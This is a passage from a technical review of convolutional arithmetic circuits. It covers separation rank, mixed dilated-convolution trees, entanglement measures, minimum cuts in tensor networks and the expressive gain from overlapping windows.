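Weight sharing offers a simpler explanation. Shallow networks with shared weights, like those in their analysis, ignore the order of the pixels, so in a binary image their scores can depend only on the number of pixels that are on, which is the blob's area. An accuracy of 77 percent means that area alone predicts symmetry fairly well in these images. With average pooling, each score is a linear function of the area, so the network can only apply a threshold to it. With max pooling, the scores depend only on which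 pixel values occur in the image. Both values occur in every image with a blob and a background, so the network cannot tell these images apart, which explains its chance-level accuracy. Weight sharing would produce these shallow results whether or not separation rank mattered.

Weight sharing also complicates the comparison between the deep circuits. Reordering the four inputs of any pooling window doesn't change the score of a circuit with shared weights. A circuit with square windows therefore gives the same score when the upper left and lower left quadrants of the image are swapped, even though the swap can make a symmetric image asymmetric. In the first layer, square windows pass on only the number of pixels that are on in each 2×2 block, which is more informative about small holes. Mirror windows pass on only the number that are on in each set of mirror positions, which is more informative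 about symmetry. Both this loss of information and the difference in separation rank could explain the observed results, and repeating the experiment without weight sharing could help distinguish the two explanations.

A synthetic test is useful because its designers know which pixels each label depends on. The blob experiment shows that choosing a window shape with this knowledge can improve a trained network, including one that uses ReLU. It provides little evidence about photographs, because nobody designed their labels to depend on one kind of pixel pair.

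### Combining several pooling trees

A network can use more than one arrangement of windows. In *Boosting Dilated Convolutional Networks with Mixed Tensor Decompositions*, Cohen, Tamari and Shashua (2017) studied what happens when two networks with different arrangements exchange intermediate results. Their networks used dilated convolutions, which combine values a fixed distance apart in a sequence and skip the values in between. WaveNet, a network Google introduced in 2016 to generate audio, stacks such layers with distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

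At each time step, a channel in such a layer computes g(a, b), where a is a weighted sum of the channels at an earlier time step and b is a weighted sum of the channels at the current time step. Setting g(a, b) = max(a + b, 0) gives an ordinary convolution with ReLU, and g(a, b) = ab gives a ConvAC. After L layers, the output depends on the last N = 2^L inputs, combined in the same binary tree as in pairwise pooling.

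Changing the distances changes the tree. With distances 2, 1, 8, 4 instead of 1, 2, 4, 8, the first layer joins input 1 with input 3 and input 2 with input 4, whereas the original network joins 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. After two layers, both networks have joined inputs 1 to 4 into one group. Neither network is more expressive than the other.

The mixed network runs both networks side by side and adds their outputs. At layers where the two trees contain the same groups, the networks swap half their channels, which adds very little to the computation needed to run both. The swaps let the computation for each shared group follow either tree and then continue in the other, so the mixed network can imitate hybrid trees that take some groups from one tree and some from the other. The number of hybrids grows exponentially with the number of shared groups. If each of the two networks has r channels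 per layer, the mixed network can reproduce any network with r/2 channels per layer that follows a hybrid tree, using half its channels for results that cross over and half for results that stay.

Cohen and colleagues needed tighter bounds on rank than the 2016 theorem's to show that some hybrids are hard for both original networks. The 2016 upper bound is often too high. For 16 patches with M = 100, 100 channels per layer and pooling in fours, it is 10¹⁰ under the chessboard partition, while the true maximum rank is 10⁸.

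The new theorem applies to any binary tree and any partition of the inputs into sets I and J, for networks that use products and have r channels in every layer. The largest groups in the tree that lie entirely within I form a cover of I, and those within J form a cover of J. The rank is at most r^m, where m is the number of groups in the smaller cover. For almost all weights, it is at least r^k, where k is the number of pairs of groups, one from each cover, that the tree joins directly. The final step, which joins the two halves of the whole input, does not count toward k.

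An example with 16 inputs shows how a hybrid gains its advantage. Let I contain inputs 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 13 and 14, and let J contain the rest.

| Tree | Pairs joined first in inputs 1–8 | Pairs joined first in inputs 9–16 | Groups needed to cover I | Rank for almost all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances 1, 2, 4, 8 | neighbours | neighbours | 4 + 2 = 6 | r⁶ |
| Distances 2, 1, 8, 4 | two apart | two apart | 2 + 4 = 6 | r⁶ |
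| Hybrid | neighbours | two apart | 4 + 4 = 8 | r⁸ |

In each half of the input, one of the original trees joins members of I with each other first, which leaves it less capacity to relate I to J. The hybrid avoids this in both halves. To match the hybrid's rank of r⁸, either original network needs at least r^(4/3) channels. For N inputs, the exponent is 3N/8 for the original networks and N/2 for the hybrid, so the ratio is always 4/3.

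The advantage grows if the trees differ in larger groups of layers. Cohen and colleagues reversed the order of the distances within blocks of k layers and connected the two networks after the first block. For almost all weights of the mixed network, neither original network can compute the same function, and nor can the sum of the two, with fewer than

$$\left(\frac r2\right)^{2/(1+2^{1-k})}$$

channels per layer. The exponent approaches 2 as k grows, so a single connection can produce an almost quadratic gap. With k = 4 and r = 128, the bound is about 1,625 channels. A hidden layer of that width has roughly 80 times as many weights as the corresponding layers of the two connected networks together.

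A test of this idea used TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 recorded sentences with a label for each speech sound. The task was to assign each sound to one of 39 categories or to a category for everything else. The networks had 12 layers with 32 channels each and received 4,096 audio samples at a time, or about a quarter of a second. One network used the standard distances and the other swapped them in pairs (the case k = 2).

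Adding the outputs of the two networks without any connections between them gave about the same accuracy as either network alone. Accuracy rose as Cohen and colleagues connected the networks at hidden layer 2, then also at layer 4, and so on, without adding computation or weights. The main experiment used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover, but a version with products showed the same trend.

The theorem explains little of this improvement. For k = 2 and r = 32, it rules out only single networks with up to 40 channels per layer, and one with 41 would still have fewer weights per hidden layer than the two connected networks (3,362 against 4,096). The connections evidently helped, but perhaps by making the networks easier to train. The experiment did not include a wider single network for comparison.

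## Entanglement, minimum cuts and the number of channels per layer

A circuit's separation ranks depend on its layer widths as well as its pooling windows. In the 32×32 example with square windows, the rank between the left and right halves could not exceed 128, the number of channels in the last hidden layer. Levine and colleagues worked out which layers set the limit for any partition. They treated the circuit as a tensor network and adapted a result from quantum physics, where researchers use such networks to study how strongly two groups of particles depend on each other.

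### Quantum states and coefficient tensors

Quantum mechanics describes a particle with M basic states by M numbers called amplitudes. An electron's spin, for example, has two basic states, up and down. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability of finding the particle in that state. N particles together need one amplitude for every combination of basic states, so their joint state is

$$|\psi\rangle=\sum_{d_1=1}^{M}\cdots\sum_{d_N=1}^{M}\mathcal{A}_{d_1\ldots d_N}\;|d_1\rangle\otimes\cdots\otimes|d_N\rangle,$$

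where |d⟩ stands for basic state number d. The amplitudes form a tensor with N indices of M values each, the same shape as a ConvAC's coefficient tensor.

In the simplest joint states, called product states, each particle has its own vector of amplitudes **v**⁽ⁱ⁾, and the tensor is **v**⁽¹⁾ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ **v**⁽ᴺ⁾. The input to a ConvAC has this form too. If **v**⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the M values f₁(xᵢ), …, f_M(xᵢ), the score of class y is

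$$h_y(X)=\big\langle\mathcal{A}^y,\;\mathbf{v}^{(1)}\otimes\cdots\otimes\mathbf{v}^{(N)}\big\rangle,$$

the inner product of two tensors, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The circuit's weights determine one of the two "states", and the image determines the other, which is always a product state.

The two fields share only this algebra. A ConvAC runs on an ordinary computer and involves no quantum effects, and its coefficient tensor need not be normalized, whereas a quantum state must be. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) also caution, in their review *When AI meets quantum information*, that classical neural networks have no true quantum entanglement. But theorems about tensor rank apply in both fields because they do not depend on what the entries represent.

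### Three measures of entanglement

Physicists call two groups of particles entangled if the joint state is not a product of one state for each group. To measure entanglement, they matricize the tensor of amplitudes and compute the matrix's singular value decomposition:

$$[\mathcal{A}]_{I,J}=\sum_{\alpha}\sigma_\alpha\,\mathbf{u}_\alpha\mathbf{w}_\alpha^{\top}.$$

The vectors **u**_α have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors **w**_α. In a ConvAC, **u**_α defines a function g_α(X_I) and **w**_α a function g′_α(X_J), as in the proof that separation rank equals matrix rank. The score is therefore

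$$h(X)=\sum_\alpha\sigma_\alpha\,g_\alpha(X_I)\,g'_\alpha(X_J),$$

which physicists call the Schmidt decomposition. Each term is a separable function, and σ_α is its strength. Dividing the squares of the singular values by their total gives shares p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … that add up to 1. Three common measures of entanglement follow from them:

- The Schmidt rank is the number of non-zero shares. For a ConvAC, it equals the separation rank.
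- The geometric measure is D = √(1 − p₁), the relative distance to the nearest separable function, which Cohen and Shashua had already used.
- The entanglement entropy is S = −Σ p_α ln p_α. It is 0 for a separable function and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the rank, when all the non-zero shares are equal.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1, because

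$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=3\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shares are 9/10 and 1/10, so the Schmidt rank is 2, the geometric measure is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, and the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33. The table compares this matrix with three others.

| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Schmidt rank | Geometric measure | Entropy |
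|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 1, 0.1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The last three matrices have the same rank, but their entropies differ by more than a factor of ten. Entropy depends on how evenly the function's squared norm is spread over the terms, whereas rank is the number of nonzero terms, regardless of their size.

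The difference grows in larger circuits because the entropies of the factors in a Kronecker product add up. The matching function for 64 patches is a product over 32 pairs. Under the interleaved partition, each pair contributes ln 2 if dark and light pairs have equal weight, for a total of 22.2. If light pairs have weight 0.1, each pair contributes only 0.056, for a total of 1.8. The rank is 2³² in both cases. Since R equally strong terms have entropy ln R, e^S is a kind of effective rank. It is 4.3 billion with equal weights and about 6 when light pairs have weight 0.1.

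Unlike the geometric measure, entropy also distinguishes clearly between large ranks. A hundred equal terms have entropy 4.6, and 2³² equal terms have 22.2. But entropy is a single number and does not determine how well a short sum can approximate the function. In the second version of the matching function, the six strongest terms account for only 76 percent of the squared norm.

The geometric measure and the entropy describe the function itself, not just its tensor, only if the representation functions are orthonormal. If these functions are linearly independent but not orthonormal, one can replace them with orthonormal combinations and adjust the first convolution's weights to keep the scores the same.

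### Cutting the network

In the tensor-network drawing of a ConvAC, the tensor δ of a pooling node, which is 1 where all its indices agree and 0 elsewhere, is often called a copy tensor. Summing over its two lower indices multiplies two vectors **s** and **t** channel by channel, which is exactly product pooling:

$$\sum_{k_1,k_2}\delta_{k_1k_2d}\,s_{k_1}t_{k_2}=s_d\,t_d.$$

The tensor network with its N bottom legs open represents the coefficient tensor, and attaching the vectors **v**⁽ⁱ⁾ to those legs gives the circuit's score for an image.

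A cut for a partition (I, J) is a set of edges whose removal separates the legs of I from the legs of J. The cost of a cut is the product of its edges' bond dimensions. The rank of the matricization is at most the cost of any cut. To see why, carry out all the sums on I's side of the cut. This leaves a matrix P, whose rows correspond to the values of I's legs and whose columns correspond to the values of the cut edges. The other side gives a matrix Q in the same way, and the whole tensor is their product:

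$$[\mathcal{A}]_{I,J}=PQ.$$

The weight of the cut is the number of columns of P, and the rank of a matrix product containing P cannot exceed it. The minimum cut therefore gives the best such bound, and the logarithm of its weight is also an upper bound on the entropy.

Copy tensors reduce the weight of some cuts. All legs of a copy tensor have the same value in every non-zero term of the sum, so a cut through several of them counts their bond dimension only once. This does not change the minimum cut when the circuit pools in pairs, because for any cut through two legs of a three-legged node, cutting the third leg instead gives the same weight. Levine and colleagues conclude that, with pairwise pooling, multiplying only within channels loses no expressive power.

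The rule matters for larger windows. In a shallow circuit, all N branches meet at a single copy tensor, so cutting any number of them there contributes a factor of only Z, the number of hidden channels. The rank is therefore at most Z for every partition, which again gives the depth-efficiency result. If the central node were an unrestricted tensor, cutting m of its legs would contribute a factor of Z^m.

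The same rule corrects Cohen and Shashua's upper bound of 10¹⁰ for 16 patches pooled in fours. The chessboard partition splits all four first-layer windows, and with 100 channels per layer, separating the two groups within a window contributes a factor of 100 to the cut. The minimum cut is therefore 100⁴ = 10⁸, which is the true maximum rank.

### When the bound is exact

The max-flow min-cut theorem of 1956 shows that the largest possible flow through an ordinary network, such as one of pipes or roads, equals the capacity of its smallest cut. In *Quantum Max-flow/Min-cut*, Cui, Freedman and colleagues (2015) asked whether a tensor network's maximum rank also equals its minimum cut. They proved that the two are equal if all bond dimensions are powers of one integer, and that the maximum rank can be smaller otherwise.

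Levine and colleagues adapted the positive result to ConvACs that pool in pairs and have separate weights at every position. If M and all the layer widths are powers of the same integer p, the rank equals the minimum cut for almost all weights. For example, a network with M = 2 and 128 channels in every layer meets this condition with p = 2.

The proof constructs one suitable setting of the weights. It replaces each edge of bond dimension pⁿ with n parallel strands of dimension p. If the minimum cut is p^K, separating I from J requires cutting K strands. Menger's theorem from graph theory then guarantees K paths from I to J that share no strand. The weights carry a separate index with p possible values unchanged along each path, and fix the index on every unused strand at 1. The matricization then contains an identity matrix with p^K rows and is zero everywhere else, so its rank is p^K.

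Because of the copy tensors, a path that enters a pooling node on strand t must leave on strand t of another leg. Levine and colleagues showed that the paths can always meet this condition at three-legged nodes. The usual determinant argument then extends the rank from the constructed weights to almost all weights. The constructed weights also give equal singular values, so the entropy is the highest that the minimum cut allows, but the argument does not extend this property to typical weights.

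For other widths, the theorem gives a lower bound on the rank, which can be below the true value. The bound is the largest minimum cut that results from rounding M and every width down to powers of a single integer p. For example, with eight patches, M = 3 and widths of 5, 25 and 25, the minimum cut between the left and right halves is 25. Rounding down to powers of 2 gives 2, 4, 16 and 16, so the theorem guarantees a rank of at least 16. The true rank is 25, because the tensors for each pair span 5 dimensions and those for each half can span 5 · 5.

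A small counterexample from Cui and colleagues shows how a network can fall short of its minimum cut. It consists of three tensors in a row:

- The middle tensor has one input leg of dimension 2 and an edge of dimension 2 to each neighbour.
- Each outer tensor has an input leg of dimension 2 and an output leg of dimension 3.

The minimum cut between the inputs and the outputs goes through the three input legs and has weight 2³ = 8. Cutting the two output legs instead gives a weight of 9. The maximum rank is only 7.

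After a change of basis, almost any middle tensor of this size becomes a copy tensor, which passes its input value, 1 or 2, to both neighbours. The left tensor maps 2 · 2 = 4 dimensions to 3, so for some vectors **a** and **b** it gives the same output for **a** with the value 1 as for **b** with the value 2. The right tensor does the same for some vectors **c** and **d**. The network therefore gives the same output for the inputs (**a**, 1, **c**) and (**b**, 2, **d**), and the difference between these inputs maps to zero. The network loses one of the eight input dimensions, although every cut has a capacity of at least eight.

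Placing many such networks side by side multiplies their ranks and their minimum cuts, so the ratio of rank to minimum cut can become arbitrarily small. The review by Cohen and colleagues states the equality for ConvACs without any condition on the widths, a stronger claim than the original paper proves.

Levine and colleagues tested how often ConvACs fall short of the bound by simulating circuits with 16 patches, M = 2 and random weights. They gave the four hidden layers different widths chosen from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, because prime numbers are as far as possible from being powers of one integer. They tested all 360 arrangements of widths with all 6,435 partitions of the patches into two equal groups, about 2.3 million cases. Only 1,300 cases (0.06 percent) fell short, none by more than 10 percent. The minimum cut is therefore a good guide to the rank at this size, though the shortfalls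 could be larger in larger circuits.

### Weight sharing can lower the rank

The proof of equality relies on choosing different weights at different positions, which a true convolution does not allow. Sharing weights can lower the rank, as in a network with four patches, M = 2 and four channels in both hidden layers. The minimum cut between the left and right pairs is 4, and all dimensions are powers of 2, so separate weights almost always give rank 4. With shared weights, the matrix for each pair is symmetric. Symmetric 2×2 matrices form a three-dimensional space, so the rank is at most 3.

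Cui and colleagues found similar losses in general tensor networks that must use the same tensor at every node of the same type. In one network whose bond dimensions are all 2, the minimum cut is 4 and the rank is at most 3. In another, the corresponding values are 8 and 6. Hastings proved in *The Asymptotics of Quantum Max-Flow Min-Cut* (2016) that the ratio of maximum rank to minimum cut approaches 1 in such networks as the bond dimension grows. *Quantum Max-Flow Min-Cut theorem* (2021) obtains equality for infinitely many n by attaching an additional entangled state of dimension n to every edge. *Matrix product states and the quantum max-flow/min-cut conjectures* (2018) shows, with an infinite sequence of examples, that the loss can persist in larger networks at a fixed bond dimension.

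Hastings's result does not extend to ConvACs with shared weights, because their pooling nodes treat both inputs alike. In the four-patch example with general M and M² channels in both hidden layers, the minimum cut is M². The rank is at most M(M + 1)/2, the dimension of the space of symmetric M×M matrices, so for large M it is at most about half the minimum cut. For the interleaved partition, however, the 2016 theorem established the full exponential rank with sharing.

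### Finding the bottleneck in a small tree

In a circuit with eight patches, M = 8 and three hidden layers with r₀, r₁ and r₂ channels, the path up from a patch first crosses an edge of dimension M. It then crosses edges of dimension r₀ below and above the first pooling node, edges of dimension r₁ below and above the second, and an edge of dimension r₂ that leads to the top pooling node.

To separate the left half from the right, one can cut a single edge above the left half (weight r₂ or r₁), the edges above its two pairs (weight r₀²), or the legs of its four patches (weight M⁴). The interleaved partition separates the two patches in each of the four pairs, so each pair needs its own cut edge. Cutting edges in higher layers cannot separate these patches, because they meet at the first pooling node.

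The table compares a circuit whose early layers are wide to one with the same widths in reverse order. It includes an intermediate partition, with patches 1, 2, 5 and 6 in one group and the rest in the other. All dimensions are powers of 2, so the minimum cuts equal the ranks for almost all weights if the circuits do not share weights.

| Partition | Minimum cut | Widths 8, 4, 2 | Widths 2, 4, 8 |
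|---|---|---|---|
| Left half against right half | min(r₂, r₁, r₀², M⁴) | 2 | 4 |
| Alternating pairs | min(r₁, r₀, M²)² | 16 | 4 |
| Interleaved | min(r₀, M)⁴ | 4,096 | 16 |

In the first circuit, the bottleneck between the halves is the last hidden layer, which has two channels. In the second, that layer has eight channels, but the rank rises only to 4, because the middle layer has four channels and the edges above the two pairs also allow only 2² = 4 combinations. Widening the last hidden layer further would not raise the rank.

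For N patches pooled in pairs, the minimum cuts are

$$\text{left–right: }\min\big(r_{L-1},\,r_{L-2},\,r_{L-3}^{2},\,r_{L-4}^{4},\ldots,r_0^{N/4},\,M^{N/2}\big),\qquad\text{interleaved: }\min(r_0,M)^{N/2}.$$

Levine and colleagues give r₀^(N/4) in their formula for the interleaved partition, but the exponent N/4 applies to 2×2 pooling windows. For pairwise pooling, counting edges gives an exponent of N/2, which agrees with the 2016 theorem.

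In a large circuit, the last two hidden layers almost always determine the left–right rank. With 1,024 patches, even two channels in the first layer would allow a rank of 2²⁵⁶ between the halves, so only the late layers can limit the rank in practice. The interleaved rank depends only on the first layer and M. For partitions made of blocks of ξ neighbouring patches, the minimum cut involves no layer above r_l, where l is log₂ ξ rounded up.

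Levine and colleagues turn this into a design rule that gives more channels to the early layers when a task depends on interactions between nearby patches, and to the late layers when it depends on interactions between distant ones. For objects of size D, the layers up to about layer log₂ D matter most. As the small tree shows, a wide late layer is useful only if the layers below it produce enough different patterns.

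The main benefit of the tensor-network form is that it gives such answers for any partition and any set of widths without a new proof by induction. Taking logarithms turns the product of bond dimensions into a sum, so a standard algorithm for flow networks finds the minimum cut quickly. Cui and colleagues did not know of an efficient way to compute the maximum rank itself. The drawing also shows that few edges connect a compact block of patches to the rest of the tree, so a circuit of this kind cannot support volume-law entanglement, in which entropy grows in proportion to the size of the block.

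Applying the design rule requires knowing which interactions a task needs. Levine and colleagues suggest favouring the left–right partition for images of faces, because the two halves of a face are strongly correlated. But as with neighbouring pixels, strong correlation does not mean that a classifier needs much interaction between them. They acknowledge that it is unclear how best to define the relevant correlations in natural data, and later work on the entanglement of data sets studied this question.

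### Digits of two sizes

Levine and colleagues tested the rule on ordinary convolutional networks with ReLU and max pooling. The networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, each placed at a random position on a black background of 64×64 pixels. They shrank the digits to 8×8 pixels for the local task and enlarged them to 32×32 for the global task. Each task had 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

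Each network began with a 3×3 convolution with ten channels. Six hidden layers followed, each with a 1×1 convolution, ReLU and max pooling over 2×2 windows. The two designs differed only in the order of the widths:

| Design | Channels in hidden layers 1 to 6 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Wide base | 4r, 4r, 2r, 2r, r, r | 31r² + 50r |
| Wide tip | r, r, 2r, 2r, 4r, 4r | 31r² + 50r |

The wide-base network was clearly more accurate on small digits, and the wide-tip network on large ones, as the rule predicts. Levine and colleagues plot the accuracies against r but do not tabulate them. Both networks did better on large digits than on small ones at every r. As r increased, all accuracies rose and the gap between the networks narrowed, which Levine and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming easy relative to the size of the networks.

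The random positions help explain why the two tasks depend on different layers. The network does not combine parts of a digit on opposite sides of one of the image's middle lines until the last pooling step. If all positions are equally likely, 99.6 percent of the large digits cross a middle line, compared with 23 percent of the small ones. The network usually combines the parts of a small digit earlier, and the late layers then only have to pass on which digit it was.

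The designs have the same number of parameters but differ in computation. Early layers process many more positions, so the hidden layers of the wide-base network perform 4 to 9.5 times as many multiplications, depending on r. This extra computation may partly explain its advantage on small digits. The result for large digits is stronger evidence for the rule, because the network that performed better on them used less computation.

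The theorem covers neither network. With max pooling, a single channel can have a rank above 1, so the weight of a cut is no longer an upper bound on the rank. The experiment suggests that narrow layers act as bottlenecks in these networks too, but it does not test whether the minimum cut predicts how severe the bottleneck is. Testing this would require varying one layer at a time and comparing the accuracies with the minimum cuts.

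Chen and colleagues consider it an open question when measures from quantum physics improve the design or training of neural networks. Several recent studies they review instead use entanglement to describe training. In grokking, a model begins to generalize only long after it has fitted its training data, and one study of tensor-network models interpreted this as a transition to a more entangled state. Another study computed the entanglement entropy of a language model's parameters during fine-tuning. These studies apply the same formula to trained weights, whereas the minimum cut limits what a circuit can represent before any training begins.

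## Overlapping windows and highly entangled quantum states

In the circuits of the depth theorem, the windows do not overlap. Most convolutional networks instead slide a small window across the image one position at a time, so neighbouring 3×3 windows share two thirds of their inputs. Sharir and Shashua (2017) extended ConvACs to such layers in *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* and proved that overlap can bring an exponential gain on top of the gain from depth.

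A layer now has a window size R and a stride S, the number of positions the window moves at each step. Windows overlap if R is larger than S. For a row of patches and a stride of 1, the layer computes

$$\mathbf{y}_i=\big(W^{(1)}\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{b}^{(1)}\big)\ast\cdots\ast\big(W^{(R)}\mathbf{x}_{i+R-1}+\mathbf{b}^{(R)}\big),$$

where ∗ multiplies vectors channel by channel. Each place in the window has its own weight matrix and bias, and the layer uses the same set at every position i. With zero weights and a bias of 1, a place contributes only a factor of 1, so the layer ignores it. An overlapping circuit can therefore imitate any circuit with smaller windows and the same strides, and overlap never costs expressive power.

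Four patches are enough to show the gain. Take M = 2, two channels and windows of three patches with stride 1. Channel γ ignores the middle place and multiplies f_γ of the first patch by f_γ of the third. The next layer adds the two channels at positions 1 and 2, multiplies the two sums and ignores the other positions:

$$\big(f_1(\mathbf{x}_1)f_1(\mathbf{x}_3)+f_2(\mathbf{x}_1)f_2(\mathbf{x}_3)\big)\cdot\big(f_1(\mathbf{x}_2)f_1(\mathbf{x}_4)+f_2(\mathbf{x}_2)f_2(\mathbf{x}_4)\big).$$

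This function compares each patch in the left half with one in the right half, and its left–right matrix has rank 4. A circuit that pools neighbours in pairs without overlap needs four channels in its last hidden layer to reach that rank. With 64 patches and windows of 33, the overlapping circuit has 390 weights, while the non-overlapping circuit needs 2³² channels.

Changing the pooling windows can also raise the left–right rank to 4, but only by lowering the interleaved rank. The overlapping circuit avoids this trade-off because the same layer, with different weights, pairs patch 1 with patch 2 and patch 3 with patch 4.

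### The bound for overlapping layers

When windows overlap, the same patch can appear in more than one factor of a product, as in f₁(x₂)f₂(x₂), so the circuit's function may have no coefficient tensor. Sharir and Shashua therefore compared grid tensors, as in the work on rectifier networks.

Their theorem concerns a grid of H×H patches cut into a left and a right half. A unit's receptive field is the part of the grid that can affect its value. It grows from layer to layer, and so does the total stride, the distance on the grid between the receptive fields of neighbouring units. Take the first layer whose receptive field is wider than H/2, and let S be its total stride. Let T be the smallest width above H/2 that the layer can imitate by ignoring parts of its windows. For almost all weights,

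$$\operatorname{rank}[\mathcal{A}]\;\ge\;D^{\,\lfloor (H-T)/S+1\rfloor\cdot\lceil H/S\rceil}.$$

The base D is the smallest of three numbers: M, the number of channels in that layer, and half the number of channels in the narrowest layer up to that point. The rank of a circuit without overlap cannot exceed the number of channels in its last hidden layer, so that layer needs at least as many channels as the overlapping circuit's rank to produce the same grid tensor, or to approximate it arbitrarily well.

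The exponent is the number of window positions. A window wider than H/2 contains patches from both halves wherever it lies, so at each position the layer can pair a left patch with a right one. Sharir and Shashua chose weights for which each pair contributes a matrix of rank D and the later layers multiply these contributions together. The result is equivalent to a Kronecker product of the matrices, so their ranks multiply. The usual determinant argument then shows that the rank is at least this high for almost all weights.

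A first layer with windows wider than H/2 and a stride of 1 gives a rank of M^(H²/2), the largest possible, if it has enough channels. Practical networks use small windows. One example alternates 5×5 convolutions of stride 1 with 2×2 layers of stride 2, on a grid of 32×32 patches with M = 64 and 128 channels in every layer. The receptive fields are 5, 6, 14, 16 and 32 patches wide, so the third convolution is the first layer to exceed H/2 = 16. Its total stride is 4, and T is 17. The exponent is therefore 4 · 8 = 32, and a circuit without overlap would need at least 64³², or about 10⁵⁸, channels. Sharir and Shashua give a simpler bound of 64²⁰ for all grids at least 20 patches wide, and they calculate 32⁹⁸ for GoogLeNet, an image classifier.

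With windows of fixed size, however, this exponent stops growing as the image gets larger. For the 5×5 design it never exceeds 128, because the total stride grows along with the receptive field. The gain is therefore exponential in the area of the windows, not in the number of patches.

### Overlap in trained networks

Sharir and Shashua tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. Each network had five blocks, with the same number of channels throughout, and each block consisted of a B×B convolution with ReLU followed by 2×2 max pooling. During training, they randomly changed either the position of the images (shifts of up to three pixels and mirror reflections) or their colour. They reported training accuracy because they wanted to know which functions the networks could fit.

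With shifted images, networks without overlap (B = 1) needed more than 2,048 channels to match networks with 64 channels and B above 2. For B = 3, that means roughly 17 million weights without overlap and 150,000 with it. With changed colours, no network without overlap matched even the smallest overlapping one, which had B = 2 and 16 channels. Overlapping networks with the same number of parameters did about equally well, whatever their window size.

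A comparison at one image size cannot establish how the gap grows, though Sharir and Shashua describe it as effectively exponential. They acknowledge that overlap might also make training easier. Another possible explanation is the pooling step. In the theorem, the 2×2 layers have separate weights for their four places, but max pooling treats all four alike. With B = 1, the network therefore cannot detect a swap of two quadrants, just as the square-window circuits in the blob experiment could not. Even the smallest overlap removes this restriction, which would explain why B = 2 helped so much and larger windows added little. A network with non-overlapping 2×2 convolutions in place of max pooling would have been a fairer comparison.

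### Why a tensor network cannot copy a vector

When windows overlap, several units in the next layer use the same intermediate result. A computer stores the result once and reads it as often as necessary, but Levine, Sharir, Cohen and Shashua proved in *Quantum Entanglement in Deep Learning Architectures* that a tensor network cannot reuse a stored result in this way.

A copying node would be a three-legged tensor φ that turns any vector **v** into **v** ⊗ **v**:

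$$\sum_i\phi_{ijk}v_i=v_jv_k\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{v}.$$

Doubling **v** doubles the left side but quadruples the right, so no such tensor exists. The copy tensor copies the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it turns (1, 1) into the identity matrix, whereas (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) is a matrix of all ones. The same linearity implies the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which states that no physical process can duplicate an unknown state.

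Levine and colleagues got around this by duplicating the inputs. Wherever the circuit uses an intermediate vector twice, their tensor network computes it twice, in separate branches that start from separate copies of the patches. For three patches with windows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the network has four open legs, two of them for patch 2, so its tensor has order 4. The circuit's tensor consists of the entries of this larger tensor for which the two indices of patch 2 are equal. A copy tensor at the bottom can enforce this equality, because the inputs that select a tensor entry are basis vectors.

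The duplicated network is a tool for proofs, not for running the circuit. With windows of size 2 and a stride of 1, a unit after L layers depends on only L + 1 patches, but its tree in the duplicated network has 2^L legs.

Physicists usually strengthen tree networks by adding tensors that connect neighbouring branches, as in the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA). These tensors create loops, which make it hard to compute a single amplitude of the state, whereas an overlapping circuit computes each amplitude in one pass.

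### Area laws and volume laws

Under an area law, the entanglement entropy of a block of particles is proportional to the size of the block's boundary, and under a volume law it is proportional to the number of particles inside. For a block of α×α particles in a two-dimensional grid, the entropy is therefore proportional to α under an area law and α² under a volume law. In one dimension, the boundary of a block is its two ends, so an area law means that the entropy stays below a constant however long the block is.

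Many states of physical interest obey an area law, including the ground (lowest-energy) states of one-dimensional systems with short-range interactions and an energy gap above the ground state. A tensor train, which physicists call a matrix product state, represents such states well. A cut through its chain crosses one bond of dimension χ, so the entropy across the cut is at most ln χ. A volume law would therefore require χ to grow exponentially with block size.

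Levine and colleagues proved a lower bound for overlapping ConvACs with L layers, windows K positions wide, a stride of 1 and no pooling until the end. In d = 1 or 2 dimensions, the largest possible entropy of a block is at least proportional to

$$\min\big(\alpha^d,\;LK\alpha^{d-1}\big).$$

The receptive field after L layers is about LK wide. If this width exceeds α, the circuit can pair almost every particle in the block with one outside it, which gives a volume law. Otherwise it can pair only the particles within about LK of the boundary. If the circuit has a 2×2 pooling layer after every convolution, the guarantee drops to min(α^d, Kα^(d−1)), because the proof then uses only the first convolution. In two dimensions the guarantee still grows with the block's boundary, so even small overlapping windows give a gain exponential in the width of the image. The 2017 bound did not establish this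 gain.

The table compares the models. The entropies in the first two rows are upper limits, and those in the next two are values the maximum is guaranteed to reach, all up to constant factors.

| Model | Entropy, block of length α | Entropy, block of α×α | Parameters for a volume law with N particles in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product state | constant | | exponential |
| ConvAC without overlap | log α | α | exponential |
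| Overlapping ConvAC, with pooling | min(α, K) | min(α², Kα) | |
| Overlapping ConvAC, no pooling | min(α, LK) | min(α², LKα) | √N |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | α | α² | N |
| Fully connected network | α | α² | N² |

A restricted Boltzmann machine has a single layer of hidden units, each of which can connect to all the inputs. The overlapping circuit needs few parameters because each layer reuses the same weights at every position. Its parameter count is proportional to LK², and for fixed K the depth L only has to grow in proportion to √N, the side of the grid.

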